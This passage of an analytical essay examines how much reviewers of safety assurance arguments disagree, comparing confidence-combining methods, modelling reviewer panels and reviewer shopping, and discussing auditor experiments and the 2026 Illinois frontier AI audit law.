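Reviewers who agree on all the scores can therefore get very different results if they disagree about the relationship. Suppose the pump's developer supports the claim about nurses with a simulated ward trial as well as the field data, and A and B give each source 80%. A considers the sources independent, so the remaining doubt is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and A's confidence is 96%. B points out that both sources involved the old pump's louder speaker, suspects that the trial rules out nothing that the field data hadn't already ruled out, and stays at 80%. B has to state this reason when using the method, whereas a single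 overall score would have concealed it, but the method does not settle who is right. When the relationship is uncertain, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives to see how much the result changes.

The right rule for combining confidence is sometimes clear. Bloomfield and Rushby return to the safety case fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied, in which a developer claims that it would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer must detect the attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system, and the confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. Because each figure assumes that the previous steps succeeded, multiplying them is exact and gives 22%. Adding the doubts gives zero confidence, and averaging the figures would give a misleading 62%.

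Other cases are less clear, even in the method's own examples. In one, the claim that software is correct depends on a correct specification (99%), a correct standard for judging test results (92%) and successful tests (97%). Bloomfield and Rushby average these to get 96%, although the three are not separate parts of the risk. If all three are necessary and independent, multiplying them gives 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the claims depend on one another in complicated ways, and they then use a Bayesian network to represent those dependencies. A second analyst could reasonably have started with a different rule or drawn a different network.

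Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method, which requires reviewers to judge the argument logically sound and deal with every defeater before anyone calculates confidence. Strong evidence that one of 21 hazards remained would stop the process before the calculation, so the other 20 could not mask it. Weighting each hazard by its share of the risk also deals with merged hazards, since a single entry that replaces 19 hazards would carry their combined weight.

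This protection depends on the reviewers noticing the problem. If B thinks of free flow and A does not, B refuses to calculate a figure for the pump argument and A may report 90%. The reviewers in the Greenwell study differed most at a step that comes before the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples and comparisons with other methods, but do not appear to have tested whether different users reach similar results.

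### Replacing numbers with words

Practitioners have doubts about precise figures. Barrett and colleagues report that, of the 19 people Diemert's team interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Diemert (2026) responds in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* with Certus, a method in which reviewers use phrases such as "very high" to express their belief in a claim. Certus represents these phrases as fuzzy sets, which are ranges with blurred edges, and the user specifies how belief in lower claims affects belief in higher ones. Belief can also depend on data from the system in use, so a hospital could tie its belief in the claim about nurses to their latest response times.

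Certus includes a step for setting deployment criteria before anyone assesses the evidence. This addresses another complaint by Graydon and Holloway, who found that few methods explained how to turn a confidence figure into a decision. It also makes it harder for a reviewer to choose a threshold to fit the result.

Expressing belief in words rather than numbers may remove small disagreements, because A's 0.95 and B's 0.90 could both count as "very high". But A and B may use the same phrase for different degrees of belief, or choose different ways of combining those degrees. Diemert evaluates Certus by analysing how belief passes through arguments of different shapes, how sensitive the results are, how well the method works on large arguments and what kinds of reasoning it can express. Diemert also presents a case study and checks the method against its requirements. None of these evaluations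 appears to compare the results of several users who assess the same argument.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) allow a claim to be only true, false or uncertain. A reviewer may call a claim true or false on the evidence only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the reviewer can justify treating it as an assumption. Any remaining uncertainty makes the top claim uncertain too.

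This removes arguments about whether 0.90 should be 0.95, but it could make disagreement about the top claim more common. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same five necessary premises, and each independently marks a premise "uncertain" one time in ten and "true" otherwise. They will disagree on 18% of the premises on average, but they will disagree about the top claim 48% of the time, because each will call it true only 59% of the time. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

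An experiment could test any of these methods for both agreement and accuracy. Researchers could give 20 reviewers a pump argument that deals with free flow, and another 20 the same argument with that premise removed. Each reviewer would state their unaided confidence in the argument, then apply the method without conferring. The method would improve agreement if the calculated results within each group were closer together than the unaided ones. To be accurate, it would also need to produce clearly lower confidence in the group with the missing premise, since a formula that gave everyone 80% would make the reviewers agree perfectly but give the regulator no information about free flow.

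## What does low agreement mean for review as a condition of approval?

A developer can use a reviewer's objections to repair an argument, and a regulator can use them to decide whether the system may go into use. Low agreement between reviewers does little harm when the objections are used for repair, and may help. But when a system can go into use only if reviewers accept its argument, low agreement makes the outcome depend partly on who did the review.

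Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a serious defect in the pump argument. If three reviewers work independently, there is a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that all of them miss it and a 78% chance that the developer hears about it. During repair, the developer can work through all three lists whether or not the reviewers agree, and a mistaken objection only takes time to answer. At this stage, the small overlaps between reviewers' lists in the Greenwell study are a good reason to hire another reviewer.

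When approval depends on review, the regulator has to turn the three reviewers' lists into a yes or a no. If only one of the three objects, the regulator must decide whether that is enough to block the pump's approval, and a mistaken objection could delay a good product for months.

Developers and reviewers may also behave differently when approval is at stake. Anthropic investigated METR's questions about Claude Opus 4 and revised its risk report, but neither review was a condition of release. A developer whose launch depends on the answers has a reason to volunteer less. Strigini suggests that experts may deny a dangerous system's hazards when they know their judgment will decide whether it goes into use, persuading themselves that the designers have dealt with every danger that matters. He mentions this only briefly and does not measure it.

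### A borderline argument

Suppose a regulator requires 92% confidence in the pump argument. Suppose also that if every qualified reviewer read it, their confidence would be normally distributed, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In this invented example, reviewers mostly differ by only a few points.

- The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations above the average, so a reviewer chosen at random accepts the argument about 34% of the time.
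- Two reviewers chosen at random reach opposite verdicts 2 × 0.345 × 0.655 = 45% of the time.
- If the developer may try three reviewers and needs only one acceptance, the chance of success is 1 − 0.655³, or about 72%.

The developer could instead improve the argument. If the improvements raised the reviewers' average confidence from 90% to 95%, a single reviewer would accept it about 73% of the time. Trying three reviewers with the original argument gives almost the same chance of acceptance and may cost less.

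Luck matters less when an argument is clearly too weak. If the average confidence were 80%, fewer than 1% of reviewers would accept the argument, and at least one of three attempts would succeed only about 2% of the time. But the borderline region is wide, because the average would have to fall to about 84% before 95% of reviewers rejected the argument.

A developer's best tactic for winning approval depends on why the reviewers differ. If the same reviewer can judge the same argument differently at different times, the developer could send it back to that reviewer a few months later. If some reviewers are always more lenient than others, a developer who has been through several reviews will know which reviewers to ask first.

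A regulator can reduce luck by averaging several reviewers' confidence. The average of three reviewers would pass the threshold about 24% of the time, and the average of nine about 12%. This makes the verdict more predictable, but it could still be wrong. If most reviewers have not read the appendix about the quieter speaker, 90% is too high, and adding more reviewers to the average will not correct it.

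### Choosing one's reviewer

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has run an undercover test of what happens when an applicant can try several reviewers. Medical trials in the United States need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable. According to BioWorld, a congressional committee asked for the test because it wanted to know whether researchers were choosing boards for quick and cheap approval.

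*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a company, forged a researcher's medical licence and sent three real boards a deliberately vague plan for testing a device on women after surgery. One board's members thought the plan "probably very safe" and voted unanimously to approve it after minor edits. They had not checked a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, although a search of the FDA's online database would have found no record of this. The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

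A real company could have gone from board to board until one approved, and then begun testing on people. That board's unanimous vote would not have shown that two other boards had serious objections.

Three boards are too few to show how often this happens, and the investigators picked boards with relatively light paperwork. Those boards may have been less careful than most. Ethics review is also only an analogy for assurance review. But because the investigators had made up the device and the company, they knew every board should have refused. It is rarely possible to know this about a real safety case.

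Applicants can also influence a reviewer they have already chosen. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The usual price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them all.

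The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. Half kept the existing system, and the other half received a package of four changes:

1. The experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

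Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and comparing each one's reports for the two groups of factories gave a similar result, so a difference in competence can't explain the improvement. Because the changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues could not tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

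Under the old system, auditors already had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. These safeguards did not overcome the auditors' interest in pleasing the factories that hired them.

Low agreement makes it harder to detect a reviewer who is lenient for the wrong reasons. If a second reviewer rejects the pump argument after a first has accepted it, the first can say that competent people often disagree. A lenient emissions test is easier to detect, because an emission has a true value that a second engineer can measure a few weeks later.

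### How many objections should block approval?

A regulator who assigns three reviewers to the pump argument still needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each reviewer catches a serious defect with probability 0.4 and wrongly blocks a sound argument with probability 0.15, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Defective arguments accepted | Sound arguments blocked |
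|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 15% |
| Any of three reviewers may block | 22% | 39% |
| Two of the three must object | 65% | 6% |
| All three must object | 94% | 0.3% |

If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of catching a defect, a majority vote accepts more defective arguments than a single reviewer does. The chance that exactly two catch the defect is 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.288, and the chance that all three do is 0.064. The majority therefore accepts 65% of defective arguments, compared with 60% for a single reviewer. Voting makes the more likely individual outcome even more likely, and here that outcome is missing the defect. If each reviewer caught it 60% of the time, a majority would catch it 65% of the time.

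The last row also describes a developer who may approach three reviewers and needs only one to accept, since the developer fails only if all three object. Letting developers shop around raises the share of defective arguments that pass from 60% to 94%, even though the reviewers are no worse.

Letting any reviewer block an argument catches the most defects, but it also blocks more sound arguments. Suppose 20 of every 100 arguments have a serious defect. A single reviewer would accept 12 of those and wrongly block 12 of the 80 sound arguments. If any of three reviewers could block an argument, the regulator would accept about 4 defective arguments and wrongly block about 31 sound ones. Ignoring reviewers' fees, the stricter rule is better if accepting a defective argument is at least two and a half times as bad as blocking a sound one.

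Wrongly accepting a system may not always be worse than wrongly blocking one, even when a defect could lead to deaths. Blocking a new pump can do harm if it would have replaced a more dangerous one, and not every bad acceptance leads to an accident.

### Defects that nobody sees

The panel figures hold only if reviewers miss defects independently, but reviewers may share blind spots. Suppose that no reviewer can see 30% of serious defects, and that each reviewer still catches 40% of all defects. Each must then catch 57% of the visible ones (0.4/0.7). Three reviewers together miss about 8% of the visible defects and all of the invisible ones, or 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.08) = 36% of the total. A panel in which any reviewer may block approval would therefore accept 36% of defective arguments, compared with 22% if the reviewers' errors were independent.

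Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help. If any one of ten reviewers could block the pump, a panel with this blind spot would still miss 30% of defects, while a panel of independent reviewers would miss fewer than 1%. Either panel would also block 80% of sound arguments if mistaken objections were independent.

The shared blind spot makes the reviewers look more consistent. Each reviewer finds the same number of defects with or without it, but the expected overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects is 40% with it and 25% without it. A regulator who chose panels for their high agreement could end up with the panel that misses more defects.

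Strigini makes the same point about formulas that combine experts' opinions, which do not remove any bias the experts share. One remedy is to choose reviewers whose blind spots differ. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers of advanced AI have both internal and external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because people have blind spots about systems they built. This should help catch defects that the developer's own staff tend to miss, but external challengers from the same small field may share other assumptions with the developer.

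### Designing a gate for reviewers who disagree

A better gate would take objections from any reviewer, as in repair, but would block the system only if an examiner upheld an objection. In the earlier illustration, at least one of three reviewers objects to 78% of defective arguments and 39% of sound ones. Suppose the examiner upholds 90% of the valid objections and 20% of the mistaken ones. The gate would then accept 29% of defective arguments and block 8% of sound ones, improving on a single reviewer in both respects. If the examiner upheld only half of the valid objections, however, the gate would accept 61% of defective arguments, no fewer than a single reviewer would.

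When approval depends on review, reviewers need to read the argument alone and write down their objections and confidence before they confer. Otherwise the regulator may be paying three people without getting three independent opinions. Reading separately duplicates work, and a 500-page safety case makes that a substantial burden. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. A regulator could save money by duplicating only the parts of the review where a missed defect would be most dangerous, or by sending a random fifth of arguments to a second team.

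The regulator would then pool the objections without counting how many reviewers raised each one. Only one reviewer may have read the appendix about the quieter speaker, but that doesn't make the objection weaker. The pooled list will be long and partly mistaken, so someone has to decide what to examine first. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence or damage the argument's logic, how likely they are to be correct, and how much work they would take to resolve. Reviewers may disagree about the ranking too, but a low rank only delays an objection instead of removing it, as losing a vote would.

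Anyone who dismisses an objection should have to give a reason that answers it. "A valve limits the flow, and these tests show that it works" answers the objection about free flow, but "the other two reviewers were not concerned" does not. Strigini argues that no simple method, such as a majority vote, can settle which expert is right, and that disagreement is a reason to re-examine the evidence and the reasoning. He would have experts criticise one another's reasoning until they agree or understand where they differ and how much uncertainty this adds to the decision. Writing reasons takes time, and a busy examiner may produce stock phrases, so a second person could check a sample of the dismissals.

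If an objection survives this process and the regulator still accepts the argument, the decision should record the dissent. A hospital that knew a reviewer had doubted the response times could measure how quickly its own nurses reach the pump. Developers may resist this. Some practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed worried that even resolved defeaters would invite undue criticism if they stayed in the case, while others thought that recording them increased confidence. A dissenting reviewer may also be wrong, and publicity could then damage a good product.

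None of this measures how many defects the reviewers catch, and accidents are too rare for the regulator to find out from them. A regulator can learn more by sometimes planting a defect in a copy of a finished argument, for example by removing the premise about free flow. Planted defects would also give reviewers feedback. Strigini notes that weather forecasters are unusually good at judging probabilities, and gives as one possible explanation that they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right.

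A few planted defects aren't enough to measure an individual reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 4 out of 10, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%, and narrowing it to ten points either way would take about 90 planted defects. A regulator could get a useful figure sooner by combining the results of all its reviewers. The test would still miss blind spots that the reviewers share with whoever plants the defects, since nobody can plant a kind of defect they have never thought of. The regulator would also have to tell the reviewers about the planted defects afterwards, so that no one acted on the altered copy.

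Finally, someone other than the developer should assign the reviewers. Random assignment prevents the developer from seeking out the most lenient reviewer, but it doesn't make reviewers agree, so a borderline argument would still have a 34% chance of passing with a single reviewer. The regulator also has to stop developers from withdrawing an argument after a bad review and resubmitting it unchanged. One way is to send every earlier review to the next reviewer, once they have done an independent first reading. These measures add administrative work and may worsen the match between the reviewer's expertise and the system. Assigning reviewers at random from a list of people qualified for that type of system would reduce the mismatch, if the list is long enough.

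Developers could still hire whomever they liked to help repair the argument. Those reviewers should not also decide approval, because they would be judging an argument they had helped write.

### In defence of disagreement and of gates

One reply to this is that disagreement is useful information and a regulator should not try to remove it. In the earlier example, a pump expert had an 80% chance of finding each pump defect and a 20% chance of finding each gap in the reasoning, while an outsider's chances were the reverse. Suppose an argument has one serious defect, equally likely to be of either kind, and either reviewer may block the argument.

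| Pair | Only one reviewer finds the defect | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 32% | 34% |
| One expert and one outsider | 68% | 16% |

The mixed pair disagrees about twice as often and misses half as many defects, so a regulator who rewarded reviewers for agreeing would make review worse at catching defects.

But the information is useful only if it reaches whoever makes the decision. When a developer hires one reviewer, there is no second opinion, and when a panel reports only its majority verdict, the decision-maker never sees the minority's reasons. The reply is a good argument for using several different reviewers and keeping their separate findings, but it doesn't justify making approval depend on one person's verdict. Some disagreement also carries no information about the system, because it arises when a reviewer misreads the question or would have reached the opposite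 verdict on another day.

Another reply is that a required review improves even work that would pass, because developers take more care when they expect a review. Some evidence supports this. Factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution when their audits became more reliable, and the dirtiest factories reduced it most. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues, 12 gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for preparing assurance cases. One had started only because a standard required it, but later came to think that preparing them was much more important than just meeting a requirement.

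Inconsistent reviewers can still deter poor work, as long as good work is more likely to pass. In the panel illustration, with a single reviewer, repairing a serious defect lowers the developer's risk of rejection from 40% to 15%, which may make the repair worthwhile. If the developer can try three reviewers and needs only one to approve, the risk is 6% with the defect and 0.3% without it, so there is little to gain from the repair. If any of three assigned reviewers can block approval, the repair lowers the risk from 78% to 39%. This is a stronger incentive, but developers who make the repair still face a 39% risk, and some may decide not to submit.

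Deterrence therefore depends more on preventing developers from choosing their reviewers than on making the reviewers agree. It also works only for defects the developer could have found. The threat of rejection might make a manufacturer test a broken speaker, but it will not make the manufacturer think of a hazard it has overlooked, such as free flow.

### Laws that rely on an outside auditor

Some governments are beginning to require outside review of advanced AI. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have similar laws, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither requires an independent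 audit.

From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire "a third party" every year to audit whether it has complied. The Act requires only one auditor, whom the company chooses and pays. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety.

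This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the audited company also chose and paid its auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings may still hope to be hired again next year. The Act doesn't limit how many years a company may keep the same auditor, and it doesn't provide for random assignment or routine second audits. It does require the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so an auditor who is too lenient risks public criticism.

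The Illinois General Assembly did not make the release of a model depend on a favourable audit report. But if one auditor would find a violation and another wouldn't, the choice of auditor still affects the company's reputation and perhaps its legal position. A critical report could help the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

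A company could commit to releasing models only after a favourable outside review. Its framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. If the framework included this commitment, the company could be penalised for breaking it. The company would still choose the reviewer unless the framework gave that power to someone else.

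The audit is also not a review of an assurance argument. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to say whether its models are safe. Two auditors should easily agree on whether the company published its framework. They may disagree about whether its safeguards match the description, and about how large a departure still counts as substantial compliance, a term the Act does not define. As Barrett and colleagues point out, developers of advanced AI have no engineering standard for how much safety work is enough. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company has followed its own framework even if other experts would consider the framework too weak.

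Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, list the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest. These details would help a reader work out why two auditors reached different conclusions about the same company. But only the lead auditor has to certify the results, and the Act does not require the report to record disagreements within the audit team. Companies may also restrict note-taking and remove sensitive information from the published copy.

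Illinois could reduce the companies' influence by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, since the Act already allows the state to charge the companies for administrative costs. It could also order a second audit of a random sample. The law probably covers few companies, though, so it would take many years to learn how often auditors disagree. There may also be too few qualified auditors to choose from.

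*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, to find and fix problems early. This would be a sensible use of review. But the duty to publish audit reports would not yet apply, so a company could also try several audit firms and keep the most lenient one for the required audit in 2028.
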